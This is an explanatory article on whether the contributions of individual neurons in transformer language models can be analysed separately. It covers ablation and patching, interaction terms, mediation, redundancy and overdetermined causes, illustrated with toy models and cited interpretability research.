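# Interdependency among neurons in language models: whether neuron contributions can be analysed separately

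## Neurons, their effects and the claim that each can be studied alone

A neuron in a language model is one of the intermediate numbers the model computes between reading a text and predicting how it continues. A model of moderate size has several hundred thousand neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, often study neurons one at a time. They switch a neuron off, or use calculus to estimate what would happen if they did, and treat the change in the output as that neuron's contribution. This is accurate only to the extent that neurons do not depend on one another. If two neurons affect the output only in combination, or if either can produce the same effect without the other, scoring each one alone misrepresents the contributions of both.

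### The feed-forward neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive and leave the rest of it in place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector at one position after layer $i$ as

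$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ the feed-forward output and $r^{(0)}$ the token's initial vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever a later layer receives from an earlier one, it receives through the residual stream.

The feed-forward part comes in two designs, and Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the formulas for both. In the older, ungated design a matrix $W_1$ multiplies the incoming vector $x$, a simple nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of the result, and a second matrix $W_2$ maps it back to the width of the residual stream:

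$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2.$$

Some models use a smooth relative of the maximum, GELU, in its place. The gated design has two matrices on the way in, and multiplies their results together coordinate by coordinate (the sign $\otimes$):

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The Swish factor acts as a gate. When it is close to zero, the coordinate stays close to zero unless the other factor is very large. Shazeer cut the number of hidden coordinates by a third to offset the extra matrix, and models with gated layers still predicted missing text better than those with ungated layers. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted this version, SwiGLU. Gemma 4's gated layer uses GELU instead of Swish.

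A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that $W_2$ multiplies, which in a gated layer means the value after the gate has done its work. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are these values and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the rows of $W_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_n w_n.$$

*From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) uses the same decomposition, in which each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. At this point the contributions of a layer's neurons are exactly additive, which partly explains why studying them individually seems natural. But the prediction also depends on later layers and a final conversion into probabilities, which are not linear.

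In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) count 352,256 neurons in Llama2-7B, with 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. BERT-base, a much smaller model used in much of the early work, has 36,864, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Every neuron has a separate value at each token position, and Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two different units.

Definitions of a neuron vary between papers, so their numbers are not always comparable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts the value before the gate's multiplication as a neuron, while older work often uses the term for a coordinate of a layer's output. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units sufficient to reproduce a model's choice of singular or plural verb, and the sets were about a hundred times smaller when they used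 the coordinates before $W_2$ instead of those after it.

### Changing a neuron and measuring what happens

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their experiments with a prompt in which a model must fill in the blank in "___ is the capital of Japan" with one word. The right answer is Tokyo. The model uses the final residual stream to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

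An experimenter has to choose a single number to track, called the output measure. It may be the probability of "Tokyo", its logit, or its logit minus the logit of an alternative such as "Kyoto".

Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and letting the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "Tokyo" then falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the neuron's single effect is −0.02. Zero is the simpler replacement, but Arora and colleagues warn that it can produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

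Patching replaces the activation with the same neuron's value on another prompt, such as one about the capital of France. Both prompts ask for a capital, so a neuron that responds only to this feature has nearly the same value in both, and patching it has little effect. Patching can have a larger effect if the neuron's value depends on the country.

The per-neuron gradient is the derivative of the output measure with respect to one neuron's activation, evaluated at the model's current state. It gives the rate at which the probability of "Tokyo" would change if that activation changed slightly. Backpropagation computes this derivative for all neurons in one backward pass, whereas ablating each neuron of Llama2-7B in turn would take 352,256 runs for this one prompt.

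That saving explains why gradients are so common in neuron research. Multiplying a gradient by the size of a change gives an estimate of the change's effect. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the activation to estimate the effect of zeroing each neuron in a layer, then checks the top candidates by actually ablating them. Attribution patching, the corresponding estimate for patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the choice of verb after "key" and "keys". Many neurons may have different values for the two nouns, but a neuron scores highly only if the model's choice of verb is also sensitive to that difference.

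### The claim

Let $S$ be a group of neurons. Write $\Delta(S)$ for the joint effect, the change in the output measure when the experimenter changes every member of $S$ in the same run, and $\Delta(i)$ for the single effect of neuron $i$. In its exact form, the claim that neurons can be studied separately is that for a given prompt and output measure

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta(i) \quad \text{for every group } S.$$

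This property is additivity. The left side minus the right side is the interaction, which is zero when additivity holds.

Some evidence supports the claim that each neuron can be studied alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines whether the effects of neurons in selected groups add up or arise only in combination, and reports one group of twelve neurons whose effects were almost perfectly additive. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Testing every subset is impossible for a whole model, since Llama2-7B has about 62 billion pairs of neurons and many more groups of three or more.

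The kind of change must stay fixed, along with the prompt and the measure, because zeroing a neuron and patching it are different experiments. The same neurons can have additive effects on one measure but not on another. Suppose that "Tokyo" and "Kyoto" are the only possible answers, that the logit of "Tokyo" is higher by 2, and that two neurons each contribute 1 to this lead. Ablating either neuron reduces the lead to 1, and ablating both reduces it to 0, so the effects on the logit difference are −1 each and −2 together, which is exactly additive. But the probability of "Tokyo" falls from 0.88 to 0.73 when one neuron is ablated and to 0.50 when both are. The single effects are −0.15 each, and the joint effect is −0.38, which is larger in magnitude than their sum of −0.30.

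Researchers who score neurons one at a time often do not need the equation to hold, and rely on one of two weaker claims. The first is that individual scores rank neurons correctly. If so, a neuron with a larger effect alone also matters more in a group, and the $k$ neurons with the highest scores form the most effective group of $k$. The second is that individual scores predict the direction of a joint change. Someone who wants to make "Tokyo" more probable could then change each neuron in the direction that makes the word more probable when only that neuron changes, and expect changing them all together to do the same.

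Additivity implies both weaker claims, but neither implies additivity. Three neurons with single effects of −0.30, −0.20 and −0.05 may have a joint effect of −0.35, which is in the expected direction but smaller than their sum of −0.55. The ranking can also fail while the direction holds. If two neurons lower the probability by 0.01 each when ablated alone and by 0.40 when ablated together, ranking neurons by their single effects puts both below a neuron that lowers it by 0.05, and selecting only the top-ranked neurons misses the pair.

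A ranking also assumes that the effects of single neurons are large enough to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on this for a model with 250,880 neurons. It measured how ablating one neuron changed the model's loss on the tokens of its written reasoning (the loss is higher the less probable the model makes the text). The median change was 0.000024, below the measurement floor of 0.0001 found with a sham disturbance no bigger than rounding error. Scores from the two halves of the data hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.059, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper concludes that scoring single neurons is ill-posed at this scale, whatever the estimator. The finding concerns passages of reasoning, and a neuron whose effect is too weak to measure there may still have a clear effect on one answer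 such as "Tokyo".

### How single scores came to guide changes to many neurons

Researchers were ranking individual neurons before today's models existed. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers in translation, and treated each dimension of the hidden state as a neuron. To rank neurons by their relevance to a linguistic property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and ordered the neurons by the size of their weights. To rank neurons by their importance to the model as a whole, they trained several models on the same task and ranked each neuron by its best correlation with any neuron in another model.

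Then they tested the second ranking on groups. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered the BLEU score, which measures the overlap between machine and human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. So the ranking separates an important group from an unimportant one, but the test doesn't show whether each of the 50 belongs in the top group or whether zeroing a different 50 would lower the score more.

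Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the classifier method to BERT, XLNet and ELMo, this time defining a neuron as one dimension of a layer's output. A classifier retrained on about 400 of BERT's 9,984 dimensions labelled parts of speech almost as accurately as one using all of them. The researchers already worried about dependence between neurons, writing that neurons "work in groups" and choosing a form of regularisation that lets correlated neurons share the weight. They also pointed out that zeroing unimportant neurons in lower layers directly affects the important ones in later layers.

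Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) drew attention to feed-forward neurons, in the present sense, with *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT-base sentences with a blank, such as one asking for the capital of Ireland, and scored each neuron by integrated gradients. To do this, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, averaged the gradient of the correct answer's probability over those steps, and multiplied the average by the normal value. Because only one neuron's activation is changed at a time, the exact integral equals the probability at the normal value minus the probability at zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of zero-ablating that neuron alone, with the sign reversed. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of a fact, which left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact.

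Dai and colleagues then intervened on each fact's knowledge neurons as a group. Setting them all to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. They also edited facts by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons, after which the new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. These results show that the selected groups matter, but not whether each neuron contributes separately. The 29.03% drop could come from separate contributions or from neurons that have an effect only in combination. In the paper's closing section, Dai and colleagues describe the interactions between knowledge neurons as under-explored.

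Later researchers kept using the procedure. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a template (score every neuron, select the top $k$, intervene on them) and lists its applications to bias, particular languages and cultures. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) applies a version of it to models that handle images and text, ranking neurons across all layers and steering the top $K$.

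Such work relies on the claim to different degrees depending on its use. Pruning removes many low-scoring neurons at once to make a model smaller, and it is safe only if neurons with small individual effects also have a small combined effect. In editing, the top-ranked neurons must together carry the fact, or the model will still give the old answer. Steering shifts activations while the model runs, and getting the direction right can be enough unless the size of the change in output must be known in advance.

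## Interaction, mediation and redundancy between two neurons

Additivity can already fail with two neurons, and three ablations are enough to test a pair: one of each neuron alone and one of both in the same run. Ablation usually lowers the output measure, so it is convenient to count a fall as positive. Let $D(1)$ and $D(2)$ be the drops when an experimenter ablates neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone, and $D(1,2)$ the drop when both go together. For a pair, the interaction is then

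$$I(1,2) = D(1,2) - D(1) - D(2).$$

The difference $D(1,2) - D(1)$ is the effect of ablating neuron 2 when neuron 1 is already ablated. The interaction is therefore also the amount by which ablating neuron 1 changes neuron 2's effect, and the same holds with the neurons swapped.

Four toy models show what can produce an interaction. Each has two neurons with activations $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and ablating a neuron sets its activation to 0.

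| Toy model | Output | Drop, neuron 1 ablated | Drop, neuron 2 ablated | Drop, both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Product | $x_1 \cdot x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chain | $x_2$, where $x_2$ copies $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either suffices | $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the sum, each neuron independently adds 1 to the output. The product needs both neurons, so ablating either one removes the whole output. The single effects therefore add up to 2, although the original output was only 1. The chain has the same effects for a different reason. Neuron 2 takes its value from neuron 1, so ablating neuron 1 switches off both.

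In the last model, the output stays at 1 as long as either neuron is on, so the two neurons are fully redundant and each has a single effect of zero. A third neuron with no connection to the output would also have a single effect of zero. Only a joint ablation distinguishes it from a redundant neuron.

### Telling mediation from a product

The product and the chain have identical rows in the table, but one neuron changes the other only in the chain. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by ablating neuron 1 while freezing neuron 2 at its old value of 1. The product falls to $0 \times 1 = 0$, a drop of 1. The chain stays at 1 because its output depends only on neuron 2, which the freeze keeps on. The part of neuron 1's effect that remains under the freeze is its direct effect, and the part that disappears is the mediated effect, which normally passes through neuron 2.

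A neuron can affect the output both directly and through another neuron. Suppose neuron 1 has activation $x_1 = 1$, neuron 2 copies it, and the output is $x_1 + x_2$. Ablating neuron 1 lowers the output by 2, ablating neuron 2 lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. With neuron 2 frozen, ablating neuron 1 lowers the output by 1, so half of neuron 1's effect is direct. The single effects sum to 3, more than the whole output, because both include the contribution of 1 that passes through neuron 2.

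In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this second pattern amplification. They note that ordinary patching of whole components does not distinguish it from pure mediation, and they recommend path patching, in which the changed value of one component reaches only one chosen later component.

Even if one neuron affects a second and the second affects the output, ablating the first may leave the output unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have lived anyway. Two neurons can behave the same way. Suppose neuron 2 copies neuron 1, and the output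 is $1 - x_1(1 - x_2)$, which is 1 when both are on. Ablating neuron 2 alone lowers the output to 0, but ablating neuron 1 also switches off neuron 2 and leaves the output at 1. Testing the effect of ablating each neuron individually therefore identifies neuron 2 but misses neuron 1, which activates it.

Mueller expects such cases to be common among neurons. They cannot arise if neuron 1 can move neuron 2 to any of its possible values and every path from neuron 1 to the output runs through neuron 2. He thinks neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many neurons influence any later neuron and many paths bypass it.

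Mueller's own demonstration concerns learned features, which are directions that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) finds in a model's activations. Earlier researchers had looked for the features that let Pythia-70M, a small language model, continue a numbered list. They kept only features with a large enough effect on the model's output, and one important feature for finding the next item in a sequence seemed to have no earlier features feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. He found a chain of earlier features leading up to it, from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of increasing sequences.

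### Switching neurons on instead of off

An experimenter can also start with both neurons at 0 and switch them on, counting a rise in the output as positive. In the product, switching on one neuron has no effect and switching on both raises the output by 1, so the interaction is +1. In the either-suffices model, switching on either neuron alone or both together raises the output by 1, so the interaction is −1. Both signs are the reverse of those in the table. In the chain, switching on either neuron alone or both together also raises the output by 1, but the interaction is still −1. Switching neurons on is therefore a second way to tell a chain from a product.

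The reversal comes from counting falls as positive in one experiment and rises as positive in the other. If $f(x_1, x_2)$ is the output for two neurons that an experimenter can set independently, and every change keeps its own sign, the interaction is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

from either starting state. It is always +1 for the product and −1 for the either-suffices model. The starting state decides whether the single effects are visible. Someone who scores neurons one at a time will find both neurons of a product by ablation and neither by switching them on, and the other way round for two redundant neurons.

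Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for patching, with the product as an AND gate and the either-suffices model as an OR gate. They use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run reveals both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate, while copying in the opposite direction reveals only the OR gate's two inputs.

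They also give an invented example that includes a neuron. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. On this prompt, disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. On a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's value brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone works only because its restored value already includes the head's contribution.

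As an extreme case, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs pairs of prompts on which patching any one of several components is sufficient, but ablating any one of them has no decisive effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes that a successful patch identifies one way to control a behaviour. To show that the model needs the patched components on a given prompt, researchers must also ablate them and state what they held fixed.

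Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, averages over starting states instead of choosing one. Suppose that each input of an OR gate is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. Setting one input can change the expected output by at most $1 - p$, because it makes a difference only when the other input is off. Setting both can change the output by 1. Jansma counts $1 - p$ as redundant influence and the remaining $p$ as influence that requires changing both inputs. When $p$ is 0.1, switching on either input usually changes the output, but when $p$ is 0.9, changing the output usually requires switching both off. For an AND gate, the two amounts are swapped. Two neurons can therefore be redundant on most prompts in one dataset and jointly necessary on most prompts in another, even though the model's weights are the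 same.

The replacement value matters too. If an experimenter replaces the two activations of the product by averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ instead of zeros, the interaction with signs kept is

$$x_1x_2 - m_1x_2 - x_1m_2 + m_1m_2 = (x_1 - m_1)(x_2 - m_2).$$

With both activations at 1 and both averages at 0.9, this is only 0.01. The single drops are 0.10 each and the joint drop is 0.19, so the neurons look almost additive, whereas under zero ablation all three drops are 1. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a similar conflict in a trained model, where zero ablation and replacement by values from other prompts disagreed completely about the same neurons.

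### Interaction depends on the output measure

In the earlier example with "Tokyo" and "Kyoto", effects that were additive in logits were not additive in probability. The size and even the sign of such an interaction depend on the starting logit. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, and that two neurons each add 1 to the logit of the first while the logit of the second stays at 0. The table shows how much the first answer's logit, probability and natural log probability rise when an experimenter switches on one neuron or both. Values are rounded.

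| Starting logit | Output measure | Rise, one neuron | Rise, both neurons | Sum of single rises | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | Probability | 0.231 | 0.381 | 0.462 | −0.081 |
| 0 | Log-probability | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.760 | −0.194 |
| −4 | Logit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −4 | Probability | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.059 | +0.042 |
| −4 | Log-probability | 0.970 | 1.891 | 1.939 | −0.048 |

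The neurons have the same effect on the logit in every row. The interaction comes from the curve that converts logits into probabilities, which is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1. When the logit starts at 0, the first neuron moves it away from the steep part, so the second raises the probability less than it would alone. When the logit starts at −4, the first neuron moves it closer to the steep part, so the second raises the probability more. The neurons' effects on the log-probability are nearly additive while the answer is improbable and become less additive as it becomes more probable.

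Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Where measures give different results, they trust the difference between two logits most, because the logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream. They allow for exceptions, since the normalisation before the logits is not linear and some components have outputs that depend on those of earlier components.

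They are more cautious about measures that take only a few values, such as whether the model ranks the right answer first. Suppose the right answer trails by 1.5 logits and each of the two neurons adds 1 to its logit. Neither neuron alone changes the model's top answer, but the two together do. On this measure, each neuron alone has an effect of 0 and the pair has an effect of 1, even though their effects on the logit are additive.

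Some interactions remain when any increasing function is applied to the output. In the product model, the output is 1 when both neurons are on and 0 in the other three states. An increasing function gives the first state one value and the other three a single lower value, so the interaction cannot disappear. The same is true of the either-suffices model, which has three high states and one low one. An interaction in probability comes from the final conversion to probabilities if it vanishes in logits, and from earlier in the model if it remains.

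### Groups of three or more

The interactions of all pairs do not determine what happens when an experimenter ablates three neurons. A third-order term has to account for whatever the single neurons and the pairs leave unexplained:

$$\begin{aligned} I(1,2,3) = {} & D(1,2,3) - D(1,2) - D(1,3) - D(2,3) \\ & + D(1) + D(2) + D(3). \end{aligned}$$

This is inclusion and exclusion. Subtracting the three pairs removes each single effect twice, so the formula adds the single effects back once. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply the general version, the Möbius transform, to ablation effects. For a group $T$ it is

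$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|}\, D(A),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of neurons in $T$ and $D$ of the empty group is 0. Running the transform in reverse recovers the joint effect as a sum over smaller groups. For three neurons,

$$\begin{aligned} D(1,2,3) = {} & D(1) + D(2) + D(3) \\ & + I(1,2) + I(1,3) + I(2,3) + I(1,2,3). \end{aligned}$$

This equation holds for any model and any output measure. Additivity is the special case in which every term for two or more neurons is zero.

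Extending two of the toy models to three neurons shows why pair interactions are not enough. If the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ with all three neurons on, ablating any one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, since one remaining neuron is sufficient. All pair interactions are therefore 0. Ablating all three lowers the output by 1, so $I(1,2,3) = 1$. For the product of three neurons, ablating any one, two or all three gives a drop of 1. Each pair interaction is then −1, and the third-order term is $1 - 3 + 3 = 1$. The expansion gives $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$, which is the correct joint drop.

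The number of terms doubles with each added neuron. Gong and colleagues avoid listing them when they want to know how one component relates to a group that an experimenter has already removed. For neuron 3 and the group of neurons 1 and 2, the change in neuron 3's effect after the removal is

$$D(1,2,3) - D(1,2) - D(3) = I(1,3) + I(2,3) + I(1,2,3).$$

Computing this total takes two more ablations per candidate, whatever the size of the removed group. The researchers use the total to find attention heads that take over from others, but the identity also applies to neurons.

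A still cheaper check comes from MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. They suggest ablating a whole set of components and comparing the result with the sum of the single effects. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists without locating it. A match is weaker evidence, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. For example, let all three neurons be on and let the output be

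$$\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) + x_1x_3.$$

Ablating neurons 1, 2 and 3 separately lowers the output by 1, 0 and 1, and ablating all three together lowers it by 2, the sum of the separate drops. Yet $I(1,2)$ is +1 and $I(1,3)$ is −1. This is why the definition of additivity requires equality for every group. MacLeod and colleagues add that researchers who do not measure interactions in effect assume they are zero.

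### Correlated activations are a different matter

Researchers can measure whether two neurons tend to be active together by recording activations without changing any, but this correlation does not determine whether the neurons interact. Two neurons that both respond to the word "Japan" may have perfectly correlated activations, but if the output is their sum, they do not interact. Conversely, neurons that respond to unrelated words may be uncorrelated and still be redundant on a prompt that contains both words.

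*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. An input is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The input, both nodes and the output always have the same value. The recorded values would be the same if the output were the product of the nodes, or a copy of only one of them. Jansma argues that causal influence must be measured by intervening, because recorded values alone do not determine what happens when someone changes one of them.

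Correlation can still affect the interactions an experimenter observes. For the product under mean ablation, the interaction on one prompt is $(x_1 - m_1)(x_2 - m_2)$, and its average over the dataset is the covariance of the two activations. If the activations are uncorrelated, this average is zero, even though individual prompts may have large positive or negative interactions. MacLeod and colleagues define an average interaction for any function of two inputs, and covariance is the special case in which the function is a product.

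Dependence between activations also affects how an ablation can be interpreted. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing both activations with their averages puts the pair at the centre of the circle, a state it never enters, and changing only one usually takes the pair off the circle too. The resulting effect is real, but it comes from a combination of activations that the model does not produce by itself. Such neurons can have a correlation of zero even though the value of one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

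### Overdetermined causes

The either-suffices model is a version of an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Mueller starts from David Lewis's counterfactual theory, in which one event causally depends on another if it would have occurred with the other and would not have occurred without it. Ablation directly tests the second condition. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and it breaks. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. The breaking therefore depends on neither throw, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither caused it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

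In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons both raise the activation of a third. Either one alone raises it almost to its maximum, so the other adds little. For example, suppose the third neuron's activation follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability above, with an input of −3 that each of the two neurons raises by 6. Its activation is almost 1.00 with both on, 0.95 with one on and 0.05 with neither. Starting with both on, ablating one neuron lowers the activation by 0.05 and ablating both lowers it by 0.95, about ten times the sum of the single effects. The two neurons need not respond to the same thing. In another of Mueller's examples, one detects geographical terms and the other political terms, and both support the prediction of a country's name. Their effects may be indistinguishable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would distinguish them.

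Preemption is a related case. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would have broken it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats overdetermination and preemption as two patterns in which the same simple test fails, because removing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged. In neurons, preemption corresponds to one neuron backing up another. Let the output be $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is 0 when $x_1$ is 1, and 1 when $x_1$ is 0. Ablating neuron 1 activates neuron 2, so the output stays at 1.

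Freezing the second neuron at its old value distinguishes the two patterns. If an experimenter holds the backup at its old value of 0 and ablates neuron 1, the output falls to 0. In the overdetermined case, the second neuron's old value is already 1, so freezing it changes nothing and only ablating both neurons has an effect. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern uses this idea in his modified definition of causation. It lets one hold other variables fixed while testing a cause, but only at the values they actually had, as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) searches for circuits of attention heads in a similar way, fixing selected later components at their values on the starting prompt so that they cannot compensate.

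Mueller considers preemption easier to handle than simultaneous overdetermination, because ordinary ablation would find the primary component, and an experimenter could then remove it and see which others become important. If the backup compensated perfectly, the first step would fail, since ablating the primary component alone would have no effect. In practice, the compensation seems to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, leaving 0.3 for an ablation to detect. In simultaneous overdetermination, ablating a single component may have no remaining effect to show the experimenter where to look.

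Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that redundancy may be more common for some kinds of behaviour than for others, in which case the omissions would distort the overall picture. The second is that the rock-throwing stories concern events that either happen or do not, while networks have graded effects. He grants that graded measures make partial causes easier to handle, but replies that researchers usually then apply a threshold and discard every component below it. In the numerical example above, a threshold just over 0.05 would exclude both neurons.

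*Representation in large language models* (2025) offers a more optimistic reply from philosophy of mind. It compares an overdetermined output to a house that a grease fire and a lightning strike burn down together. Researchers cannot rerun the fire, but they can rerun a model on the same prompt as often as they like and remove a different candidate each time. If the behaviour is overdetermined, that is itself an interesting result. This is right in principle, but removing the candidates one at a time is not enough. If the behaviour survives the removal of either neuron alone, the two could be redundant or irrelevant, and researchers have to remove both at once to tell which. There are billions of possible pairs, so they also need a reason to test that particular pair.

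In the example of two copying nodes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a circuit that keeps only the first node reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does one that keeps only the second. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because the nodes are interchangeable. The ambiguity disappears if the circuit must also predict what happens when an experimenter sets one node to 1 while the input is 0. The real output rises whichever node is set, and only a circuit with both nodes predicts this. Mueller's main recommendation is similarly that researchers activate components that are off as well as ablate those that are on. This works when some prompt leaves both redundant neurons off. In a large network, where redundancy can depend on context, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding interventions that separate the pathways an open problem.

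It is uncertain how much of this happens in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as widespread, but in its example from language models, later components compensate for ablated ones, which Mueller classifies as preemption. He conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also thought that when several causes produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them measurably changes the effect.

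## Where neurons affect one another inside a transformer

Two neurons can interact only if some step between them and the output measure does more than add their contributions. A transformer repeats the same few steps in every layer, so we can follow a neuron's output through the model and check each step.

### Neurons in the same layer

At each token position, every neuron of a feed-forward layer reads the same input vector $z$. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the activation of neuron $u$ in an ungated layer as

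$$a_u = \phi(w_u \cdot z),$$

where $w_u$ is the neuron's own row of input weights and $\phi$ is the activation function. No other neuron's activation appears in the formula. The same holds in a gated layer, where a neuron multiplies two factors that depend only on $z$ and its own weights. Ablating one neuron therefore leaves the activations of all the others in its layer exactly as they were, and mediation between them is impossible.

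Many models sum the scaled output vectors of a layer's neurons and add the result unchanged to the residual stream, so the neurons' effects on the stream just after that layer are exactly additive.

The exceptions come from normalisation, which keeps the size of the model's vectors under control. The most common form today is RMSNorm, which Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, write as

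$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}} \otimes \gamma.$$

Here $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector, $d$ its number of coordinates, $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant and $\gamma$ a set of learned multipliers. Apart from fixed factors, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first and adds a learned constant at the end. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can merge the subtraction, the multipliers and the constants into neighbouring weight matrices because these operations are linear, but they cannot merge the division, which is nonlinear.

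Models differ in where they normalise. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the first three arrangements below, where $x$ is the stream, $F$ is an attention or feed-forward part, and $N$ is the normalisation.

| What the model normalises | New residual stream | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Input of each part | $x + F(N(x))$ | GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3, first Gemma |
| Stream after each addition | $N(x + F(x))$ | BERT |
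| Input and output of each part | $x + N(F(N(x)))$ | Gemma 2, 3 and 4, GLM-4 9B |
| Output of each part | $x + N(F(x))$ | OLMo 2 |

Gemma models began normalising both input and output in the second generation, according to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the current models still do. The formula in OLMo 2's own report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), normalises only the output, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) classifies the model the same way. However, Kim and colleagues group OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, as does *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025).

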